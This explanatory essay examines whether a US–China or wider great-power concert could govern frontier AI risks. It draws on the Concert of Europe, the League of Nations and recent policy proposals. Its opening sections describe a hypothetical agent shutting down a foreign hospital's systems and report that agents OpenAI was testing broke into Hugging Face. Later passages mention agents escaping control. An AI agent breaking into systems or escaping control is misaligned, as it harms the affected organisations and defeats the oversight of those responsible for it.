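# Great-power coordination bodies for frontier AI risks and their limits

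## What a great-power directorate for AI would be and what it would decide

A great-power directorate for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a small group of leading states, perhaps joined by the companies that build the most capable systems, that settles a few dangerous questions about AI among its members. No such body exists. The closest is the dialogue between the United States and China, whose governments agreed in September 2026 to open a line for warning each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

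Such a group would face questions like whether an incident caused by an AI agent was an accident or an attack. For example, a company in one country might build an agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the agent might shut down a hospital's computers in another country or get into a military network there. Someone would have to decide within hours whether it was deliberate. The company may not yet know why its agent did this, and its government will probably know less. The injured country's government can see the damage and perhaps where it came from. It may start a conflict over a software fault if it mistakes an accident for an attack, but if it makes the opposite mistake, the attacker learns that it can pass off attacks as accidents.

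Something close to this has already happened inside one country. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* mentions this as one reason for the recent alarm among governments. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, so American investigators and courts could deal with the break-in. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, no investigator or court would have had authority over both sides.

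### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them. OpenAI's newest models are frontier AI, but a program that only reads hospital scans is not, however well it does so. Because the most capable systems change every few months, lawmakers have mostly used a steadier measure, the amount of computation that goes into training. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, compares South Korean, Chinese and draft American rules and finds that they could share a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), combined with evidence that the model can do things earlier ones could not.

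Since September 2026 the US government has called AI "super intelligence" (SI), while the Chinese text of the same agreement kept "AI", as the two statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. But researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a future AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks.

A directorate is a small group of the strongest actors, who settle among themselves certain questions that affect everyone else. Washington and Beijing would be acting as a directorate if they decided between themselves which AI incidents count as attacks and other governments had to accept the decision. A concert is a directorate of great powers that works by regular consultation and consensus, without binding rules. The name comes from the Concert of Europe, through which five powers managed the continent's disputes after 1815.

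Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics*, sets out the minimum requirements for a concert. It has at least two members, who choose themselves and accept one another as great powers. They try to make war among themselves rarer and less severe by giving way on some interests, but they still compete over others, and war remains possible. Unlike allies, they do not combine against a named enemy. They probably also confine themselves to security. Because this account requires only two members, an American-Chinese concert is conceivable. Humphreys also leaves open whether every member must be a state. He has the European Union in mind, but the same question arises for companies that develop AI.

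In a collective security arrangement, all members promise to act together against any member that commits aggression. The League of Nations and later the United Nations adopted this principle, under which members owe help to a member that another invades, even when the invader is their friend. In collective defence, a group of allies promises to help one another against attack, normally from outside the group. NATO is an example. Article 5 of its treaty requires members to assist an ally under attack, though not necessarily with armed force, and they have invoked it once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

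A veto lets one member block a decision alone. Each of NATO's 32 members has one, since all must agree that an armed attack has occurred. CEPA, a think tank on European security, points out that each member then chooses its own response, so an ally could vote in favour and then offer only verbal support. The best-known veto belongs to the five permanent members of the Security Council, because the United Nations Charter requires their concurring votes for any decision beyond procedure.

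### How a directorate differs from collective security

| | Directorate | Collective security |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | The strongest few, who choose themselves | In principle every state, weak or strong |
| What triggers action | Whatever the members judge dangerous enough to discuss | Aggression by one member against another |
| How members decide | They consult until none of them objects | They follow a procedure fixed in advance, usually a vote |
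| Who is bound | In law nobody, though outsiders have to live with the result | Every member, by a promise made before the event |

Suppose the hospital is in Kenya and an American company's agent did the damage. Under collective security, Kenya could call on every other member for help. But their promise to help would mean nothing until they agreed that the damage was aggression and that the United States had committed it, and an agent's behaviour is poor evidence for either. Under a directorate, the United States would explain itself to China, or to whichever powers could make trouble, and Kenya would hear the outcome. This would be quicker, but it would help Kenya only if some member of the directorate happened to want what Kenya wants.

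A deeper difference between a collective security system and a great-power directorate is who consents to it. States that join a collective security system have at least agreed to the commitments that others may later enforce against them. Only the great powers consent to a directorate, as a discussion in E-International Relations observes. Existing bodies mix the two designs. For example, nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but the veto gives five of them something like the standing of a directorate.

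### The decisions it might handle

A directorate would govern only part of AI, and the few decisions it might make begin with when governments should warn each other. They would need an incident channel, a standing line for warning another government of a dangerous event involving one's own AI systems, and a notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which a warning is required. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel but have published no threshold. The Tribune doubts that the channel will be much use without one, because the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked only because both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like. GCSP offers a candidate list of incidents to be reported within about 72 hours, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological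 safeguards and a significant loss of control. That deadline may suit a company reporting to a regulator, but in the hospital case the injured government would have chosen its response long before 72 hours had passed.

Another decision is how far to keep humans in charge of military decisions, which US and Chinese leaders have already discussed. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes this as the main result of otherwise modest talks. Two years later Presidents Trump and Xi apparently went further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using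 AI, but that no written statement from the meeting contains this. "Involved" could mean that a general weighs the evidence, or only that an officer approves whatever the AI recommends because there is no time to do anything else.

A directorate would also have to decide whether an AI incident was an accident or an act of aggression. NATO's members faced a similar question in 2001. On 12 September, one day after the attacks, they decided that Article 5 would apply if it turned out that the attack had been directed from abroad (decision reprinted in Small Wars Journal, 2015). A directorate could likewise agree what follows from each finding before the facts are known. Jamie Shea, a former NATO official, told Forces News that a severe enough cyberattack could also bring in collective defence, so the damage itself need not be the obstacle. NATO's condition would be harder to apply to AI, because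 a company in one country may build an agent that a customer in a second country runs on servers in a third, and perhaps nobody directed it to do what it did.

Slowing a dangerous development would be much harder for the members, because they would have to restrain themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the training of AI systems, with verification (checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence that each party keeps its promises). Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, thinks neither power can accept an enforceable deal at present. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China will not let third parties look at confidential model weights and training processes.

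Last, the members might act together against a third party. An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues for an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, under which members would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation to deter outsiders from building it. A milder form is already under discussion. In May 2026 Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Few governments will object to that, but they are more likely to object to action against a medium-sized state that trains its own large model, since that state has broken no promise and had no part in setting the limit it is accused of exceeding.

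### Why so few actors matter, and why nobody stands above them

A group of two or three powers is at least arguable for frontier AI because so few can build it, though such a group would make little sense for fisheries or trade. The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That leaves around 5 percent for everyone else, including Russia, India and Japan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts American and Chinese companies far ahead of all others in frontier models, and The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability.

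The United States and China together also outspend the rest of the world on AI, though the spending figures are less exact. Chatham House gives $110 billion of reported private AI investment in the United States and a forecast of $98 billion for China in 2025. The American figure covers only private money and the Chinese one apparently does not, so they don't show that the two countries spend nearly the same amount.

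Inside those countries, much of the power lies with developers. Chatham House argues that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, and governments lack the computers, the staff and often the legal authority to check them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. In the hospital case, the people who could read the agent's logs and explain what went wrong would work for the developer, so a directorate made up only of governments would have to ask them for that explanation.

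This concentration applies to building frontier models and much less to using models that already exist. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to run, and The Indian Express notes that these models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. A criminal gang could build a damaging agent on one of them without approval from Washington or Beijing. Which countries should belong also depends on the issue. Russia has little of the world's AI computing capacity, but an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons would be clearly incomplete without its arsenal.

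No police force or court can compel these few actors. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only when they have accepted its jurisdiction. The Security Council can order sanctions or force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto any such measure against themselves. A new authority looks unlikely. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Council in September 2026 that his government rejects centralised international control of AI. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler rather than disorder. *From Balance to Concert* (Jervis 2011, first printed in 1985) explains why anarchy makes cooperation hard. Each state has to look after its own safety, and what one does to feel safer tends to make its rivals feel less safe. A bargain among the leading AI powers would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning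 that each party would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

### The case for a small group and the case against

Both sides make predictions that can be tested against earlier bargains between rivals. Advocates argue that two governments could move faster than a large body. A UN expert group on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms, which would be too slow for models that change every few months. Two governments with an open line could compare accounts on the day of an incident. They could also tell each other things that neither would say in front of 193 states, such as which safeguard failed or what the agent can do. That is the number of states the UN convened in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for its own dialogue on AI, according to Brookings (2026). Advocates add that the two governments have the capacity to act, because the laboratories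 are on their territory and the armies are under their command. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* holds that the hard problems of AI oversight will need both dominant powers directly involved. The claim about capacity is the weakest of these. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in frontier AI and finds that none of them clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or risk talks with China. Authority is scattered in China too, so a president's promise could easily fail to reach an office able to carry it out.

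Critics object first that the excluded countries have not agreed to such a directorate. Council on Foreign Relations' *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, which favours a concert of six members, concedes that it would sacrifice representation for effectiveness. Ian Hall, an international-relations scholar in Australia, expects great-power bargaining to harm weaker states, as it did in the nineteenth century. Many governments want something else. In September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, Kenya among them, called for common standards, mandatory testing and possibly a UN body to verify compliance, and by the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Critics also object that the great powers are rivals. Trump has said that whoever wins the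 AI race "is probably going to win, period", a remark that GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes with concern. A government that believes this has little reason to slow down or share what it knows. The two objections conflict to some extent, since powers too hostile to agree on anything can hardly run the world together. But rivals may agree most easily on measures that burden other countries, in which case weaker states would be excluded without gaining much safety.

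## The Concert of Europe and proposals to revive it

Europe's great powers ran a directorate for much of the nineteenth century, and most proposals for a new one draw on it. Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and France fought no war against one another from 1815 until 1854, after fighting one another for most of the previous quarter century. Supporters take this as evidence that rivals with different political systems can manage dangerous questions together. Sceptics think the five were tired of war and fairly satisfied with what they held, and would have kept the peace without the meetings.

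### How the Concert worked

The Concert grew out of the alliance that defeated Napoleon. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia promised not to make a separate peace with France and to stay allied for at least twenty years. Two months later they added a secret clause to the peace treaty with France, under which the four alone would settle the principles of the new balance of power. The smaller states did not see the clause and so could not object to it. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, treats its adoption as the first time the strongest states gave themselves a separate official rank.

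The Congress of Vienna then redrew Europe's borders, and its Final Act of June 1815 combined more than a hundred territorial settlements into one treaty. A power that broke one settlement therefore put the rest in doubt, including those that benefited it.

The procedure came from Article VI of the Quadruple Alliance, which the same four powers signed in November 1815. They agreed that their rulers or ministers would meet at fixed intervals to consult on common interests and consider how best to keep the peace of Europe. The article committed them only to talks, and it contained no voting rule, no dates and no penalty for staying away.

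France joined three years later. At a congress in Aachen in 1818, the four powers agreed to withdraw their occupying troops in return for an indemnity, and they admitted the restored French monarchy to their meetings. Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, explains that they expected an isolated and dissatisfied France to become a permanent threat. As a safeguard, they also secretly renewed their alliance against France at the same congress.

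The powers soon stopped meeting at fixed intervals and instead met when a crisis arose. Typically, a revolt or small war broke out, one of the five powers proposed a conference, and the host country's foreign minister met with the other four powers' ambassadors. They negotiated until they had a text that all five could accept, or at least would not actively resist, and sent it to the parties in dispute. If the parties refused, the powers could mediate, send warships or, in rare cases, authorise one of the five to use force. Lascurettes lists 26 such meetings between 1814 and 1913.

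The powers sought consensus, but no member had a veto. A power that disagreed could stand aside while the others acted, and sometimes the others pressured it to give way. At Vienna, Prussia wanted all of Saxony but had to settle for part. Lascurettes thinks that a formal Prussian veto would have upended the congress over this one question.

The most important rule was that no power would change Europe's borders alone. The rule also covered gains from joint action. When several of the powers intervened in the Greek revolt against the Ottoman Empire in the 1820s, they declared that none of them would seek territory, exclusive influence or trading privileges that other nations could not also have. The great powers also took care not to humiliate one another. For example, they did not invite a small state to a conference if it was a great power's enemy.

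### The split at Troppau, 1820

The treaties of 1815 left unclear whether the Concert should deal with revolutions inside a country. The question became urgent in 1820, when liberals in Spain and Naples forced their kings to accept constitutions. The Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, wanted the powers to act together against revolutions. His British counterpart, Castlereagh, thought they should act only if a revolution clearly threatened peace between states. He stayed away from the congress that met at Troppau to discuss the question.

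Austria, Russia and Prussia went ahead without Castlereagh. In the Troppau Protocol they declared that a state whose government had changed through revolution in a way that threatened other states would lose its membership of the European alliance. If the danger was immediate, they would bring the state back into the alliance, by force if necessary. Castlereagh accepted that a power could intervene in its own sphere when a revolution endangered it, as Austria claimed the one in Naples did. But he regarded such intervention as an exception to be judged case by case, and he refused to agree in advance to a rule covering every revolution in Europe.

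Austria invaded Naples the following year and restored the old regime, and in 1823 a French army did the same in Spain, although Britain disapproved. Müller holds that Britain finally prevailed, because suppressing revolutions never became a common aim of the Concert. That is true of the doctrine, but the liberals in Naples and Spain were still suppressed.

The Concert survived the quarrel. Castlereagh told his ambassadors to say that the disagreement affected no other subject, and the five powers went on to cooperate over Greece and Belgium. But the quarrel is a warning to governments that leave a central term vague to reach agreement. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents without publishing what counts as one, and they may discover during the first serious incident that they meant different things.

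### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

The Concert did better over Belgium. In 1815 the powers had joined the Belgian provinces to the Dutch kingdom as a barrier against France. The Belgians revolted in August 1830, and the Dutch king asked the powers for help. Russia, Austria and Prussia disliked the revolt on principle. France, which had just had its own revolution, sympathised with the rebels, while Britain mainly wanted to keep France from taking Belgium. A general war could have started if France had annexed Belgium or Russia had sent an army west to put down the revolt.

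Representatives of the five powers met in London in November and called for an armistice. In December they accepted that Belgium would be independent, and in January 1831 they declared that it should be permanently neutral, so that none of them could use it against another. The Belgians then chose a son of King Louis Philippe of France as their king. Louis Philippe declined on his son's behalf because Britain would have treated the choice as a French annexation. The Belgians instead chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with close ties to Britain.

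The five powers found it easier to agree among themselves than to make the Dutch comply. A Dutch army invaded Belgium in August 1831, and French troops drove it back and then went home. In 1832 Britain and France blockaded the Dutch coast, and the French besieged the Dutch garrison in Antwerp. The three eastern powers neither joined in nor prevented this. The Dutch king did not give way until 1838, and the treaties of 1839 required Belgium to return some territory it held. All five powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, which lasted until Germany invaded in 1914.

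A collective security system would have started by identifying the aggressor. The Dutch king could have claimed help against rebels in 1830, and the Belgians could have claimed help against the Dutch a year later. The London conference mostly avoided that judgment and looked for an arrangement that all five powers could accept. This kept the powers from fighting one another, but they settled the borders of both countries without consulting the people who lived there.

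It is uncertain how much credit the conference deserves. The Tsar had wanted to send troops against the Belgians, but a Polish uprising that began in November 1830 occupied his army for most of the next year. Lascurettes counts the enlarged Dutch kingdom among the Concert's successful buffer states, even though it broke apart after fifteen years. It would be fairer to say that the powers replaced a failed buffer with a better one without fighting over it.

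### Egypt, 1840

In 1840 four of the powers settled a dispute over Syria against the wishes of the fifth, France. Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt in the Ottoman sultan's name, had conquered Syria, and in 1839 his army routed the sultan's. France backed him and wanted him to keep Syria. The others feared that the Ottoman Empire would collapse and that they would then have to fight over its territory. After months of talks the British foreign secretary, Palmerston, stopped waiting for French consent, and in July 1840 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed a convention with the sultan. It allowed Muhammad Ali to keep Egypt for his family and southern Syria for his lifetime if he withdrew quickly from the rest, and the four powers would use force if he did not.

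The French learned of this afterwards and were furious. Their prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, called up troops, and there was talk of war on the Rhine. Meanwhile, British and Austrian ships bombarded the Syrian coast, and Muhammad Ali lost Syria within months. King Louis Philippe did not want a European war, and he parted with Thiers in October. In July 1841 France signed a convention with the other four powers and the sultan that closed the straits at Constantinople to foreign warships in peacetime. Louis Philippe said that all the great powers were responsible for keeping the European equilibrium.

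The Concert survived because the other four powers wanted France back and offered it a quick way to return, and because the French king cared more about his place among the powers than about Syria. The Concert also needed enough members to form a majority. An American-Chinese directorate for AI would have no majority to outvote a reluctant member, so each country would in effect have the veto that members of the Concert lacked.

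### 1848 and the Crimean War

The next generation of statesmen got on less well. In 1848 revolutions broke out across Europe, and Metternich, the last of the Concert's founders in office, fled Vienna. Lascurettes argues that the new leaders had little experience of the Concert and depended more on public opinion, so they found it harder to justify concessions to disliked foreign governments. Each time one power took something for itself, the others could more easily do the same.

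The Crimean War began with a quarrel between France and Russia over the rights of Catholics and Orthodox Christians in the Holy Land, then under Ottoman rule. Russia then claimed a right to protect the sultan's Orthodox subjects, and in 1853 it occupied two Ottoman principalities on the lower Danube. The other four powers met in Vienna and drafted a compromise note, much as they had in earlier crises. Russia accepted it, but the Ottoman government insisted on changes and declared war that autumn. Britain and France joined the war against Russia in March 1854.

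Historians still disagree about who broke the Concert's rules. Müller sees the war as an extreme way of enforcing its norms, because two members went to war after a third had abandoned restraint. Paul Schroeder, an American historian of the period whom Lascurettes follows here, put much of the blame on Britain and France for challenging and humiliating a fellow great power. The peace of 1856 gives Schroeder's view some support. It barred Russia from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea, and Russia, which had been one of the main defenders of the 1815 settlement, now wanted to overturn part of the peace. Russia did little to stop Prussia from defeating Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 and 1871.

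### Did the Concert keep the peace?

The Concert coincided with relative peace in Europe before 1854, but this does not show that it caused the peace. European wars were rarer, shorter and less deadly than in comparable periods of the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and according to figures that Lascurettes cites, no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859.

Sceptical political scientists offer simpler explanations. The powers had fought for more than twenty years and were in no condition to do it again soon. They had also distributed territory and influence roughly in line with military strength. Branislav Slantchev argues that the states most able to upset the settlement therefore had the least reason to, which would make it a self-enforcing agreement that hardly needed conferences. Others doubt that the Concert was ever more than rhetoric.

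Schroeder rejected the balance of power as an explanation because eighteenth-century statesmen had also tried to balance power and had gone to war constantly. Their successors repeatedly reached agreed solutions to bitter disputes, and he found nothing comparable in the earlier period. He thought these later statesmen had learned a different way of dealing with one another. Jervis treated exhaustion as a cause of the Concert rather than an alternative explanation for the peace. He argued that concerts form after a great war against a state that tried to dominate the rest, because such a war makes the next one look unbearable and leaves the victors used to working together. On this account, the Concert would weaken as memories of the war faded. The leading AI powers would also lack the experience that brought the five together, since they have fought no such war.

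The best evidence that the Concert affected its members' behaviour would be a power that held back when it could safely have taken more. Lascurettes gives several examples, above all Russia's restraint towards the declining Ottoman Empire. In 1829 a Russian army stood within reach of Constantinople, and the Tsar settled for modest gains. However, his advisers had just told him that a weak Ottoman neighbour would suit Russia better than a partition from which the other powers would also profit. The Concert may have made this choice easier by assuring Russia that the others would hold back as well, but Russia had a reason to hold back even without that assurance.

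The number of meetings is also inconclusive evidence of whether the Concert worked. Müller, using the work of the historian Matthias Schulz, notes that the Concert met most often between 1849 and 1869, a period that included the Crimean War and most of the wars of German and Italian unification. He infers that the members were working hard to prevent and limit wars, but one could equally infer that the meetings no longer worked.

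This is partly why scholars cannot agree on how long the Concert lasted. Henry Kissinger and others date its end to the early 1820s, when the powers split over revolutions and their rulers and foreign ministers almost stopped meeting in person, but the Belgian settlement came later. Müller and Schulz extend it to 1914, because conferences continued and ended several crises in the Balkans and over colonies. Lascurettes chooses the middle of the century, because after 1856 the powers still met but could no longer agree on the questions they cared about most. His date fits the evidence best if the test is whether members showed restraint on important matters, which would mean the Concert lasted about four decades.

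Even at its most active, the Concert had no way to limit new weapons. Müller describes how mass production and rapid invention kept changing what counted as advanced armament in the later nineteenth century. Russia, which lagged in technology, proposed limits, and Britain resisted them because it wanted a free hand overseas. AI raises a similar difficulty, since the leading state has the least reason to accept a limit, and a state that is behind will be suspected of wanting one because it is behind.

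Lascurettes draws several conditions for success from the Concert. A concert has to include the states that actually hold power, whether or not the others like them. Members should agree on how they will consult before they try to agree on substance, because the founders of the Concert would probably have failed if they had started with the hardest disputes. They should value agreement for its own sake and give way on lesser interests to preserve it. Discussing many subjects at once also helps, because a member that loses on one can gain on another. Finally, leaders need some protection from public opinion, which Castlereagh had so little of that onlookers reportedly hissed at his coffin.

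These conditions come from a single case, so they are closer to informed suggestions than tested rules. If they hold, the incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a sensible place to start, because it is mostly procedure. Shielding decisions from the public would be much harder now, and harder to defend if they concerned systems that ordinary people use every day.

### Haass and Kupchan's global concert

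The idea of a new concert has come back many times since 1914. Aspenia Online's *The elusive Concert of Powers* finds traces of it in the Council of the League of Nations and mentions Franklin Roosevelt's plan for "Four Policemen". The best-known recent version is the 2021 proposal by Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Charles Kupchan, a political scientist at Georgetown University.

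An outline published by the Council on Foreign Relations proposes six members for a revived Concert: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. According to the outline, these six account for roughly 70 percent of the world's economic output and military spending. Each would send a senior permanent representative to a standing headquarters with a secretariat, whereas the original Concert had no permanent staff. Leaders would hold regular and emergency summits. Four regional organisations, including the African Union and the Arab League, would keep delegations at the headquarters without being members and join discussions that concerned their regions.

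The body would consult but not take binding decisions. Its members would try to reach a common position on a crisis or a new rule, and the United Nations or another existing organisation would then adopt the decision and carry it out. Members would oppose the use of force to change borders or topple governments unless there was an international consensus for it. But each would keep the right to act alone when it thought its vital interests were at stake. Haass and Kupchan hoped that constant discussion would make acting alone rarer. They listed norms in cyberspace among the subjects that existing institutions neglect.

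Their criticism of existing bodies persuaded more people than their proposal did. The New Statesman (2021) found them most convincing on faults such as the vetoes that hamper the Security Council and the G20 summit statements that avoid difficult topics. Kupchan has since widened the plan. In Georgetown School of Foreign Service's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, an interview from September 2026, he expects each region to develop its own rules and wants a system of concerts to coordinate them from above. He also says that many professors, himself included, have had little exposure to AI. His case for concerts is therefore about great powers in general, and someone would still have to work out whether it applies to AI.

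### Objections and replies

Stewart Patrick, then a colleague of Haass and Kupchan at the Council, dismissed their plan as nostalgia. In *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*, published in *World Politics Review*, he called it an anachronism that could create more problems than it solved. Other critics have been more specific, and Haass and Kupchan answered some of them in *Foreign Affairs*, in an exchange that *Al Majalla* reprinted.

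Nicu Popescu of the European Council on Foreign Relations accused Haass and Kupchan of misreading history. By his count, the Concert's peaceful phase lasted only 38 years, while the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war for 43, and few people want the Cold War back. Haass and Kupchan accepted the figure and said they would gladly take a similar peace until 2060. This is a reasonable answer, but they did not address Popescu's other argument, that the old diplomacy worked because members might join forces and attack one that misbehaved, and that nuclear weapons have made this threat much less believable. A possible reply is that fear of nuclear war also gives governments a strong reason to talk, although it gives them less reason to make concessions.

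Another worry is that a concert would divide the world into spheres of influence, regions where one great power's wishes come first. The New Indian Express' *Power of two, shadow of three, an order in flux* argues that in a partnership with China, the United States would cede some regional dominance to Beijing in exchange for stability elsewhere. Haass and Kupchan reply that spheres of influence are likely to return if nobody sets up a concert. The original Concert is an awkward example for them because it had spheres too. In an earlier book, which Lascurettes quotes, Kupchan described how the members avoided quarrels by deferring to Britain in the Low Countries, to Austria in northern Italy and to Russia in parts of eastern Europe.

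O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) defend such deals more openly. They call the 1938 and 1939 bargains with Hitler strategic disasters but argue that other bargains calmed relations between great powers and sometimes protected smaller states. The question may matter less for AI, because an agent that escapes control can do damage in any power's sphere of influence.

Critics also doubt that the members agree at all on what makes an international order legitimate. Popescu gave the example of 2014, when Russia sent troops into Ukraine. He wrote that China would hardly have joined Western sanctions, and that NATO members would have had to choose between their allies and the concert. Haass and Kupchan called this a false choice. Alliances would stay in place, and the United States and its democratic partners would make up four of the six members. That would reassure the United States, but Russia and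 China might see little reason to join on those terms.

The powers of 1820 disagreed deeply about revolution and still worked together, but the original Concert depended on their agreement about borders. Russia, one of the six founding members in the proposal, had already rejected that rule by annexing Crimea, and it invaded the rest of Ukraine a year after the proposal. The lack of a shared view of legitimacy is probably the plan's most serious weakness. It would be less of a problem for a directorate confined to AI incidents, because members could agree to prevent accidents without agreeing on borders.

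The states left outside have a different complaint about legitimacy, that nobody consulted them. It begins with the choice of members, since any criteria will exclude some states. An international study group that included Lascurettes and Müller tried to choose members by objective standards. It used eight indicators, including population, military spending and contributions to peacekeeping, and counted a state as meeting one if it ranked near the top in the world. Ten states met at least five and qualified for the smallest version of the concert. Haass and Kupchan include Japan, which met five, but leave out Brazil, which met all eight. None of the eight indicators measures technology, and a list based on the ability to build frontier AI might include only two states.

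Alan Alexandroff and Colin Bradford, two specialists on international summits, objected that six members are also too few in practice. They wrote that India and Japan could not mediate between China, Russia, the United States and Europe, whereas in the G20 smaller groups can form around each issue and draw the rivals in. They wanted to give the G20 a small secretariat and let it discuss security. Haass and Kupchan answered that twenty members are harder to manage than six, and that governments already prefer small groups for difficult problems. They cited the talks on Iran's nuclear programme, the six-party talks on North Korea and the four-country group on Ukraine. These examples show that small groups are popular, but North Korea built its bomb despite the talks, and the group on Ukraine did not prevent the invasion of 2022.

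A better reply is that outsiders can gain from a peace they did not design. Müller argues that small states had no real say in the Concert's main decisions but profited from the stability. Concert members even helped the Swiss keep Neuchâtel against the claims of the Prussian king. He also notes that the powers suppressed the Poles, whose wishes conflicted with their own. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, they avoided a clash over colonies by dividing Africa among themselves. Outsiders benefited when the members wanted quiet, but not when the members wanted something the outsiders had. A government today might therefore accept a great-power agreement to prevent AI accidents but distrust the same group if it began to decide who may train large models. Such distrust is already visible. After Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Shenzhen* (2026) asked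 whether the world was watching the birth of "an exclusive great-power cartel".

Müller's work with Carsten Rauch, his co-editor on a book about a modern concert, suggests one way to reduce the problem. The Concert's main norms, such as restraint over territory and joint efforts to settle disputes, are now part of the United Nations Charter and bind every UN member. A concert today could therefore complement existing law by giving the strongest states a place to work out how to keep rules they have already accepted. Outsiders could at least judge its members by a shared standard. Haass and Kupchan's version fits this only in part, because it would let a great power act alone over whatever it decides is a vital interest, while the Charter lets a state use force alone only in self-defence. The approach has less to offer for AI at present, because the Charter has no rule on how to treat an attack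 that nobody ordered.

### The reported "Core 5"

A version of the idea appeared to have reached the White House in December 2025. Defense One (2025) reported that a longer, unpublished draft of the US national security strategy proposed a "Core 5" of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. The group would hold regular summits on specific themes, starting with Middle East security and relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia. The White House denied that any version existed other than the published 33-page strategy, according to a Censor.NET summary of Politico's reporting (*Trump administration discusses creating alternative to G7 with China and Russia*). In the same summary, a former official from Trump's first term said people had talked about the G7 and the Security Council being unfit for a world with new major powers, but nobody had formally discussed a Core 5.

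The Core 5 is better treated as a reported idea than as American policy, because the draft is unpublished and its existence has been denied. It includes five of the six powers that Haass and Kupchan said a concert would need, leaving out the European Union.

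## Collective security in the League of Nations and the United Nations

Governments have twice tried to replace management by a few great powers with collective security, first in the League of Nations from 1920 and then in the United Nations from 1945. The League failed when great powers challenged it. The UN has lasted longer, partly because its founders gave a few great powers a directing role within it, but that compromise now limits what the UN can do about AI.

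### What collective security needs

Under collective security, states promise to help any member that is attacked, even if the attacker is their friend. This promise is supposed to deter attacks. If fifty countries will respond to an attack on any one of them, even a strong state should expect to lose, so nobody should have to fight.

Collective security deters aggression only if the members can agree on who the aggressor is, often while each side is blaming the other. They must also be willing to bear losses, and perhaps fight, for a country most of them have no stake in, although each would prefer that the others do it. Deterrence also requires that no state be too strong for the others to punish. They could not defeat a country with a large nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable losses, and they would hesitate to cut off trade with a country that supplies most of their oil or computer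 chips.

### Abyssinia, 1935 to 1936

When Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931, the League's Council needed a unanimous vote to demand a withdrawal, and Japan voted no. A commission of inquiry travelled to the region, but the League's Assembly did not adopt its findings until February 1933. Japan then left the League and kept Manchuria.

Abyssinia, as Europeans then called Ethiopia, should have been an easier case for the League, which it had joined in 1923. Italy invaded on 3 October 1935 after months of open preparation. Four days later the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty. Italy could not block the finding because it was a party to the dispute, and 50 of the 54 states in the Assembly agreed with the Council. Article 16 of the Covenant committed them to treat such a war as an act of war against all of them and to cut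 off trade and finance with the offender at once.

They did less than that. From 18 November, members stopped lending Italy money, buying its goods, and selling it arms and certain materials, such as rubber, tin and nickel. But they left out oil, coal, iron and steel, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to the ships that carried Italian troops to East Africa. Oil mattered most, because Italy produced almost none and its army depended on lorries and aircraft. Canada's delegate proposed in November to add oil to the list, but his government disowned the proposal a few weeks later.

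The League left oil out of its sanctions on Italy partly because the United States had never joined the League. An embargo would have achieved little if American companies had replaced the missing supply, and their shipments to Italy were already rising. League experts estimated in February 1936 that an embargo would take about three and a half months to work if the United States limited its sales to their normal level.

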